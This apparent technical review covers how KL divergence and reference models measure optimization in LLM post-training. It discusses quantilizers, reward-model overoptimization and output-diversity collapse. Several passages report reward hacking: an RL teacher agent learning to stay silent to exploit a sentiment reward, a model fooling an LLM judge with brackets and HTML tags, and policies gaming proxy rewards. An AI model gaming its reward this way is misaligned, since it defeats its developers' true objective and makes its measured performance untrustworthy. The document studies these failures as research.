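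The condition is not enough if outputs can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of the reference's outputs cause a loss of 100 and another 1% bring a gain of 100, neither captured by the score. The average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful outputs score well and the beneficial ones badly, sampling from the top tenth makes 10% of outputs harmful and removes the beneficial ones, for an average hidden effect of −10. Increasing the gains and losses equally can make this average arbitrarily bad while the reference's average stays at zero. Carey proves that in such cases only plain imitation of the reference has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey calls it unrealistic to rule out very large benefits for AI systems in general, but leaves open whether the quantilizer's assumptions hold for particular tasks.

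Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using human play as the reference and giving the agents a misleading score. In a pinball game, players could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the misleading score in every game, and the quantilizers did better on the designer's true objective. Sampling from the top hundredth clearly improved on simple imitation in a game about a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Human play was a good reference here, and most of the safety came from staying close to it.

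*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) argues that quantilizing a language model adds few bits of optimization for the sampling it requires, so developers would do better to train larger models for longer. Reaching 10 bits takes about 1,000 samples per answer. A reply under the post makes the narrower case that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate a distribution, when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need very hard filtering.

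### Ten rounds of taking the top half

Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and each new checkpoint behaves like a quantilizer that samples from the top half of the previous one's outputs. At each update, a reviewer notes that expected harm is at most twice that of the model already in use. The original model gave a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies.

| Round | Cap relative to the previous checkpoint | Cap relative to the original model | Most frequent possible danger |
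|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times | 1 in 25,000 |
| 5 | 2 times | 32 times | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 2 times | 1,024 times | about 1 in 98 |
| 17 | 2 times | 131,072 times | every reply |

The reviewer's statement is true at every round, but after ten rounds a danger could be 1,024 times as frequent as it was originally. Each round at most doubles the probability of any output, so ten rounds can multiply it by at most 1,024. Unlike KL divergences, these caps multiply exactly along a lineage, even if every round ranks outputs by a different score.

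Whether the danger grows that much depends on where the dangerous answers rank. If they are the highest-scoring answers, they survive every round and their probability doubles each time. If they are around the 60th percentile of the original model's answers, they survive the first round and disappear in the second.

The developer can legitimately restart the count by measuring the harm of a later checkpoint directly. If tests show that the checkpoint after round 5 also gives dangerous answers at most once in 100,000 replies, it is as good a reference as the original. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 replies with no dangerous answers, and testers would have to be able to recognize a dangerous answer. The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on that ability once someone has established how harmful the reference is, so a developer who restarts the count by testing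 gives up some of that advantage. An untested checkpoint has only the 1,024-fold cap, however close it is to its predecessor.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes many actions in a row. If it picks each of ten actions from the top half of what the reference would do, it can make a particular sequence up to 1,024 times as likely, even though no single step looks unusual. This is one way to understand MIRI's remark that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to rank and sample whole sequences, which is much harder.

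### Why the base model may be the wrong anchor

Using the base model as the reference avoids this compounding, at least for post-training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that it may still be the wrong reference. Developers trust the base model because they trust the people it imitates. But the model only predicts what people would write, and a policy can stay close to that prediction while moving very far from what people would actually write.

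Their simplest argument concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ base) small, which mainly requires the base model to give reasonable probability to whatever people do. Giving a small probability to things people never do barely increases this divergence. Suppose the base model matches people except that it presses a certain button 1% of the time, and people never press it. KL(people ‖ base) is then only 0.01 nats. For a policy identical to the base model, KL(policy ‖ base) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

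The main argument has four steps:

1. An imitator that reasons carefully must stay uncertain in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that come close to maximizing a reward are often simple, in the sense that a short computer program can specify them.
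4. A careful imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behavior.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable form of Bayesian prediction that gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of its program. Any hypothesis about how a person behaves, such as "acts as a careful teacher", can be altered to "acts as a careful teacher until event E happens, and from then on maximizes reward U". If the alteration adds Δ bits to the program, the altered hypothesis starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change their relative weights. When E happens, the predictor still gives reward-maximizing behavior at least roughly that much weight, and a policy that switches to maximizing has a KL divergence of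 at most about Δ bits from the predictor. This bound applies to the whole sequence of actions, so with Δ = 30 it is about 30 bits whether the policy takes a hundred actions or a million.

More training data helps very little. It raises Δ by making unprecedented events more complex to describe, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets. They also show that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the total probability moved, would be worse. Under that limit, the policy moves as much probability as it can to the highest-scoring actions, even when the reference perfectly imitates the people.

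To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, using its base model as the reference. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the agent's total KL divergence from the base model over the conversation within 10 or 20 nats. The usual per-token penalty had proved hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned one.

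With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so each additional silence added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it also moved toward silence but couldn't reliably get empty replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

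A model with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its base model can reliably do something that the base model does in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. When they made conversations longer with the same total budget, silence was about as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. Developers who track divergence per token could miss this increase, for the same reason that step-by-step comparisons don't show the growth of a ten-round quantilizer.

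The experiment supports the claims that a base model leaves simple, unhuman behavior within reach and that reinforcement learning finds it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being rewarding. They used one model, one crude reward and a handful of training runs, and left out one 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little. The formal result assumes an idealized predictor that no language model matches. The published version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), also states that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty toward a purely predictive policy, but many reinforcement learning runs, including those for Olmo 3, have no such penalty.

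But their point about measurement doesn't depend on a penalty. KL divergence from the base model measures how far a model has moved from a predictor of text, and it may understate how far the model has moved from anything a person would do. The same applies when the reference is an SFT model, which predicts the answers of whoever wrote its training examples. It also applies to quantilizers. Sampling from the top tenth of a base model's outputs caps harm at 10 times the base model's own, but people's good behavior doesn't establish how much harm the base model does.

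Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which they sum up as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model that remains plausible given the data. Suppose three plausible models of an investor give a risky trade probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0, and a safe one 0.8, 0.99 and 1. The pessimistic reference gives the risky trade 0 and the safe one 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to asking a human for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, the reference never gives a trade more probability than the real investor would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference is therefore at least as close to the investor.

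Nobody knows how to compute this reference at the scale of a modern language model, so they could not test it. They hesitate to recommend approximating it with a group of separately trained models, because the group might miss a plausible possibility. The method could also hold back abilities beyond those of people. In theory, though, requests for help become rare over time.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested a more practical remedy, applying the KL penalty at several scales. Text that looks normal token by token might look strange in a summary, so a penalty on summaries could catch it, though the commenter noted that this needs testing. However, summarizing two sets of transcripts can never increase the KL divergence between them, so an agent within 10 nats of the base model stays within 10 nats when their summaries are compared. A summary-level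 penalty would be much better at catching the silent teacher if its reference came from real conversations, where a teacher who never speaks is presumably far rarer than in the base model's output.

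## Training experiments with a known reward

Cohen and colleagues could tell that their silent teacher was exploiting its reward because they had chosen the reward themselves. Outsiders rarely know the reward behind a released model, so they can't tell whether a large KL divergence reflects better answers, a flawed reward or a change of style. Researchers can check this in a synthetic setup, where a large reward model, called the gold model, stands in for human judgment and picks the better answer in many pairs. They train a smaller proxy reward model on those choices, optimize a language model against the proxy alone, and use the gold score to check whether the optimization still helps. Overoptimization means that the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

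### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the version of this experiment that later work builds on. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized GPT-3 models that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The SFT model was the reference for both axes of their graphs. They measured KL divergence from it and shifted every reward model's scores so that the SFT model averaged zero.

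One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy preferred "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it preferred an answer about a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one again had a good gold score. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the curves were

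best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the SFT model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar rise in proxy score. Best-of-n only selects among answers the SFT model writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, and its KL from the SFT model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimization different methods apply, because changes unrelated to the reward increase KL, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. When they used the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

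KL was still useful within one optimization method. For example, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A reader therefore needs to know the optimization method and the values of a and b to tell whether a model 30 nats from its SFT model is before or after its peak gold score.

Growth with the square of the number of steps means that d grows in proportion to the steps, as it would on a straight path. Gao and colleagues used the same assumption to predict what happens if developers divide the run into k rounds and train a fresh proxy for each:

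R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The new proxies add b·d·log k to the final gold score because overoptimization starts over with each one. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the distances from each round add up.

### Four rounds from three starting points

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such rounds. They used a small policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

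1. Sample pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy.
2. Have the gold model pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Train a new proxy on these choices, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. Choose a starting policy and train it against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

The starting policy in step 4 could be the original SFT model ("From SFT"), the previous round's final policy ("Take last"), or a policy whose weights average those of the previous round's starting and final policies ("LITI"). Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds.

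| Start of each round | KL from the SFT model at the start of rounds 2 to 4 | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| From SFT | Zero | Improved over the rounds and was the most robust |
| Take last | Large, because the rounds compound | Overoptimized again in round 2; average no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |
| LITI | Large | Improved steadily on average but did not catch up with From SFT |

The clearest evidence that the starting point matters comes from runs whose proxies learned from an equal-sized sample of all the preference data so far. The From SFT runs improved with each round, whereas the Take last runs never recovered. The runs that overoptimized most did not recover under LITI either, although LITI did better with the larger proxy.

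In the first round, the gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats from the SFT model. Best-of-n would need n to be at least 10⁸⁷ to get that far.

Suppose that every round moves the policy 100 nats from where that round started, always in the same direction. After four rounds, the From SFT model is 100 nats from the SFT model, and the Take last model is 1,600 nats from it, since d grows from 10 to 40. A reader who saw only the distance from the start of each round would see 100 nats for both models every time and wrongly conclude that the two procedures optimize equally hard.

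The real Take last runs could look even less optimized. Wolf and colleagues attribute the runs' failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers became less varied after so much optimization. With so little variety to select from, a later round may barely change the policy. Someone comparing it with the previous round would then see a small KL divergence and a flat gold reward, and might call it weakly optimized. Measured from the SFT model, it is heavily optimized and has a poor gold reward.

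Under From SFT, comparing successive models can cause the opposite mistake. The final models of rounds 3 and 4 both descend directly from the SFT model, so neither is an ancestor of the other. If KL behaves like a squared length and the two rounds moved in unrelated directions, two models that are each 100 nats from the SFT model are about 200 nats apart. A reader would then see a large change between releases even though both models are equally far from the SFT model.

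Distance from the SFT model measures how much optimization has accumulated across rounds, but not whether it improved the gold reward. Beyond 200 nats, the first-round policy had a negative gold reward, while policies from later From SFT rounds still had positive gold rewards at similar distances. The later rounds had better proxies, particularly when Wolf and colleagues trained them on the preference data from all rounds together.

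The forum post *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports a similar contrast for DPO training of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to express a trait called "bliss". The trait grows when each cycle continues from the latest checkpoint, but the growth "basically vanishes" when each cycle restarts from the initial model. The post's explanation is that training rewarded the model for being close to the latest checkpoint and far from the initial one.

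In an idealized case, each DPO pair ranks a reply from the latest checkpoint above a reply from the initial model. Let s be the log-ratio of the checkpoint's probability for a reply to the initial model's. The pairs then match DPO's assumptions exactly, with s as the reward. With β = 1, a fully trained model has a log-ratio of s to the model it started from. Its log-ratio to the initial model is therefore still s if it started from the initial model, but 2s if it started from the latest checkpoint, and in that case it doubles again in every later cycle.

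### Methods that move the reference during training

Some training methods replace the reference on purpose. Even ordinary PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues used, discourages large departures from a recent copy of the policy rather than from the fixed SFT anchor that Cha and Cho describe. Gao and colleagues found that adding an explicit penalty toward the SFT model worked like stopping early, leaving the gold score at a given KL divergence unchanged. PPO's built-in constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

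In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference model during training in DPO and two related methods. Their version of DPO, TR-DPO ("TR" for trust region), uses either a hard update, which copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps, or a soft update, which blends a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. They argue that a fixed reference can trap DPO in a phase where the probabilities of the training answers keep falling and those of unfamiliar text rise, and that updating the reference lets the optimization start again.

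With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on conversations, TR-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, from 18.2% for ordinary DPO to about 27.5%. On summarizing Reddit posts, TR-DPO's hard update beat DPO with Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters but lost slightly at 12 billion. GPT-4 judged the outputs in all these tests, so the verdicts were not based on a known reward.

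When the reference moves during training, the KL divergence in the training log is almost useless as a measure of total change. The logged divergence drops to zero after a hard update. With the soft update at α = 0.6, the value used in the Pythia experiments, the reference weights are on average only two-thirds of a training step old, so the log would show almost no divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also measured KL against the original SFT model. Moving and fixed references gave similar quality when this divergence was small. At larger divergences, quality fell with a fixed reference but held up better with a moving one. The best TR models were further from the SFT model than the best ordinary ones, so they look more strongly optimized when measured against the SFT model but hardly optimized when measured against the training reference.

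In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested moving references with a known gold model on the same summarization task. They compared DPO, TR-DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to the average of several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the summary supplied with the dataset.

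| Model | SFT model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference helped GRPO in three of the four cases but hardly affected DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little because it has no reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. In a second set of experiments, which used general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty at two model sizes and worse at the largest.

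In theory, a reset is equivalent to a weaker penalty. The optimal policy for the first period multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by exp(r/β). After a reset, the second period multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After i periods the total factor is exp(i·r/β), the same as for a single penalty of strength β/i toward the SFT model. A run with β = 0.05 and five periods therefore has the same optimal policy as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.01, even though its β is five times as large.

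In practice, Ackermann and colleagues could not match the resets by lowering β with a fixed reference. When they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model, resets scored higher than every penalty strength. They attribute this to training that continued after the reward had leveled off, which let the policy settle in a region where small changes to its weights mattered less and the proxy was more accurate, and to the next period starting from there. So neither β nor the KL divergence determines how well the model does on the gold reward.

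*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a more practical reason for resets. In long training runs on reasoning tasks, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the policy nearly stopped changing, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the reasoning models Kimi K1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were still trained with the penalty, but later methods gradually removed it because it restricted performance.

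### Anchoring to the base model or to the SFT model

None of these experiments trains the same model on the same reward twice, penalizing divergence from the base model in one run and from the SFT model in the other. Papers can seem to make this comparison because they use "base" loosely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the reference as often, but not necessarily, the "base model" before fine-tuning. In practice, that can be any model that training starts from. In one set of mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the row labeled "Base model" refers to Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

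Gorbatovski and colleagues come closer to comparing reference models. In one setting, they did their own supervised fine-tuning on a Llama 3 base model, and in the other they used Meta's released Instruct model instead. Ordinary DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.5% to 18.2% in the first setting and from 24.9% to 40.3% in the second. But the preference data also differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reference model.

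RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a reinforcement learning run that started directly from the base version of OLMo 2 7B, with no supervised fine-tuning and no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture calls this a healthy run. The run also shows that KL need not track reward even when the reference model and the reward stay fixed.

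The exact solution of the penalized objective predicts the result of a direct comparison. In the investment example, the base model gives the cautious and bold replies equal probability and the SFT model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the bold reply's reward is 2.2β higher, enough to multiply its odds by 9.

| Anchor used in training | Final probabilities, cautious and bold | KL from the base model | KL from the SFT model |
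|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Base model | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 2.54 bits |

The two runs use the same reward and penalty strength, but their results differ because the SFT anchor preserves the caution that fine-tuning had added. A reader who measured both models against the base model would find no optimization in one of them, while the other would look more than three times as far from its reference if measured against the SFT model.

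### What a known reward can and cannot settle

When the true reward is known, such as whether a math answer is correct, researchers can detect overoptimization directly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of correctness. The starting model solved 37.5% of the problems. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5%. A method that limits the size of the training gradients and uses no reference model raised it to 67.8%. In the corresponding runs with a smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags.

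Even then, the reference affects what a run seems to have achieved. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a model on MATH problems with a program checking the answers, and grouped the test questions by how well the starting model did on that kind of question. These are the accuracies without any regularization:

| Starting accuracy on this kind of question | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
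| Below 20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| Above 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

Training improved accuracy on every kind of question relative to the starting model. Relative to the step-250 checkpoint, later training improved accuracy on the easiest questions but reduced it on harder ones. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy gains.

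Knowing the reward doesn't settle what the trained model aims at. In another GSM8K experiment, the reward was one point for correctness plus one for formatting. The smaller model, trained without regularization, came to focus on formatting and solved 52.1% of the problems, against 56.2% for the gradient method. It may have been aiming for the total reward and pursuing it badly, aiming to format answers well, or just following habits that training had reinforced, without any aim. Distinguishing these possibilities would take further tests, such as prompts where good formatting and correct answers conflict.

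A gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones. An outsider studying a released model usually has neither the proxy nor the gold score. If its KL divergence from the SFT model is large, they can't tell whether the model is still improving on what its developers wanted or has passed the peak, let alone which reward it would pursue in a new situation.

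## Released checkpoints: how far the outputs move at each stage

Outsiders who don't know a model's reward can still sample from every published checkpoint and compare the outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters each. These were the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, school mathematics and short stories.

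### How varied the answers are

For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs from a model. A separate small model turned each output into a vector, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between these vectors:

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all 120 pairs of outputs

Here eᵢ is the vector for output i. D is 0 if all 16 outputs mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. A model that gave two unrelated replies eight times each would have a D of 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs would differ. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring.

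Averaged over the tasks, D was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The next table shows how much variety each line lost at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's D.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of six | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

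These figures give a different verdict on each final model for each reference:

| Final model | Against the base model | Against its SFT model | Against the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% less varied | About the same | About 12% more varied |
| Instruct | 66% less varied | About 45% less varied | About 10% less varied |
| RL-Zero | 7% less varied | No SFT model | 7% less varied (the previous checkpoint is the base) |

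Think has lost most of the base model's variety, but its variety changed little overall after SFT. The contrast is sharper on news summaries, where D fell from 0.279 in the base model to 0.083 after SFT and 0.059 after DPO, then rose to 0.091 after reinforcement learning. The final model is therefore 67% less varied than the base, 10% more varied than the SFT model and 54% more varied than the DPO checkpoint.

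The SFT stage of the Instruct line started from Think-SFT, but the −38 in the table compares Instruct-SFT with the base model. Compared with Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT was more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks, and its average D was more than 50% higher. Over the course of training, the line lost 62 points, regained 24, and then lost another 23 and 5. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain much of this, because Think-SFT was trained on reasoning written by only two teacher models, whereas the examples for Instruct-SFT came from several sources. They add that retraining a model whose outputs had already narrowed may have played a part.

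D measures how spread out a model's outputs are, not how far they have moved. If the base model always gave a cautious reply and the final model always gave a bold one, D would be 0 for both, although the KL divergence between them would be very large. The result also depends on what counts as variety. For short stories, D fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so Think's stories were more alike but more varied in wording.

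Low variety also doesn't show that a model has found high-scoring answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Think kept 21% of the base model's variety, but 8.6% of its answers were right, compared with 10.0% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of the 16 answers made every model worse on this task, because the models had converged on the misconception. On other tasks, variety falls partly because the model gives fewer wrong answers. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, D fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think. Among correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so most of the narrowing was among correct answers.

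### How often the answers are right

The same paper reports success rates, which can be converted to bits. On GSM8K, the base model's first attempt was right 56% of the time and Think's was right 93% of the time. A correct answer therefore scores −log₂ 0.56 ≈ 0.84 bits against the base model, or 0.94 bits using the base's 52% success rate across all 16 attempts. It scores 0.12 bits against Think-SFT, which was right 92% of the time, and 0.23 bits against Think-DPO, which was right 85% of the time. By this measure, a Think answer is under one bit from the base model, even though Think has lost 70% of the base's variety on the same questions.

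Part of the reason is saturation, since the base model already succeeds more than half the time. KL divergence has no such ceiling. Sorting answers into right and wrong, like summarizing them, can't increase it, so the success rates only set a lower limit:

0.93 · log₂(0.93/0.56) + 0.07 · log₂(0.07/0.44) ≈ 0.5 bits

Think's KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the questions, is at least this much. It is presumably far larger, because Think writes long reasoning in a style the base model seldom uses.

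A single average also hides differences between questions. The base model solved 94.8% of the GSM8K questions at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt had a 52% chance of success on every question, four attempts would have been enough to reach that figure. The failures must therefore cluster on hard questions. The base model failed all 16 times on about 5% of the questions. A correct answer to one of those probably represents several bits of optimization, while a correct answer to an easy question represents almost none.

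Harder tasks leave more room for improvement over the base model. On geometry problems from MATH, the base model was right 20.5% of the time, so a correct answer counts as 2.3 bits of optimization, and Think was right on about half. Measured against Think-SFT, which was also right about half the time, a correct answer counts as only one bit. Short stories have no right answers, so Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini choose between each model's story and the base model's. It preferred Think's in 97.3% of comparisons and Think-SFT's in 96.8%. Nearly all the change from the base model in quality, as in variety, had happened by the end of SFT.

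### What the base model can do with many attempts

All 13 models solved between 94% and 97% of the GSM8K questions at least once in 16 attempts, so the base model did as well as Think if someone picked out the right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern for RLVR more generally. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models did better when k was small, but the base models usually overtook them when k was very large. They also found that the base models could already produce the RL-trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can draw out, and that the range of problems a model can solve often shrinks during training.

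An invented case with two questions shows how a model can improve and fall behind at once.

| Model | Success on question A | Success on question B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 61% |

Training nearly doubled the average success rate for single attempts, but it made the correct answer to question B ten times rarer. With 256 attempts, either model is almost certain to solve question A, so the loss on B outweighs the gain on A. Whether the trained model looks more optimized toward correct answers than its base therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the reference.

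In *Beyond Pass@k*, one of several replies to the finding, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure itself. When answers are numbers, a model with enough attempts can hit the right one without sound reasoning. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve a given problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, the same as the RL-trained model on question B. Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if the model solves it with a reliability of at least τ. Under this measure, the rankings of popular RL algorithms change.

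*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in the large-k figures to continued training on problems the model already solves. This training gains almost nothing at large k and does harm, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve problems it never solved before. Tracking individual problems through training showed both effects. A variant that learned only from prompts on which none of eight sampled answers was right had a higher pass@256 after training than the base model on difficult benchmarks. That is good evidence against treating the base model as a strict ceiling, though the paper also supports Yue and colleagues' observation that ordinary training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with them more fully, arguing that without some outside source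 of new solutions, RLVR mostly reweights answers the model already samples.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools over several steps. On one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the RL-trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend as the number of attempts grew. The 4-point lead is small and comes from one category, and the models hardly differed on mathematics questions.

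A stricter test uses only problems on which the base model fails. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark of problems that the base model never solved within a realistic number of attempts, so any success by the trained model is new. The bits then can't be calculated exactly. If a base model failed 1,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, so a correct answer represents at least 8.4 bits, but the failures don't show whether the true figure is 9 or 90.

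Yue and colleagues make an exception for distillation, because they found that a model can gain new reasoning from its teacher. Olmo 3's Think-SFT was distilled from teachers. Within 16 attempts, Think solved 59.7% of the geometry problems, compared with 50.3% for the base model.

### Where the models choose different tokens

Several 2026 studies examine individual tokens to find where an RL-trained model diverges from its base. They give both models the same preceding text and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Either model can write that text, and the choice matters because each produces contexts that the other seldom does.

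In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had the base model answer 500 MATH problems, always taking its most likely token, and recorded which token the RL-trained model ranked first at each position. In four pairs of Qwen models, the two disagreed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they disagreed, the RL-trained model's choice was, on average, roughly the base model's second choice. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. Disagreements clustered where the base model was uncertain.

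Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take to show that the few changed tokens cause the whole gain. But the exact match is close to automatic, because using the RL-trained model's choice at every disagreement produces the text it would have written itself. A second test is more informative because it replaced tokens only where the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold, leaving other disagreements in place. This matched the trained model on one pair, came close on another and improved on the base model in the remaining two, while replacing 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens.

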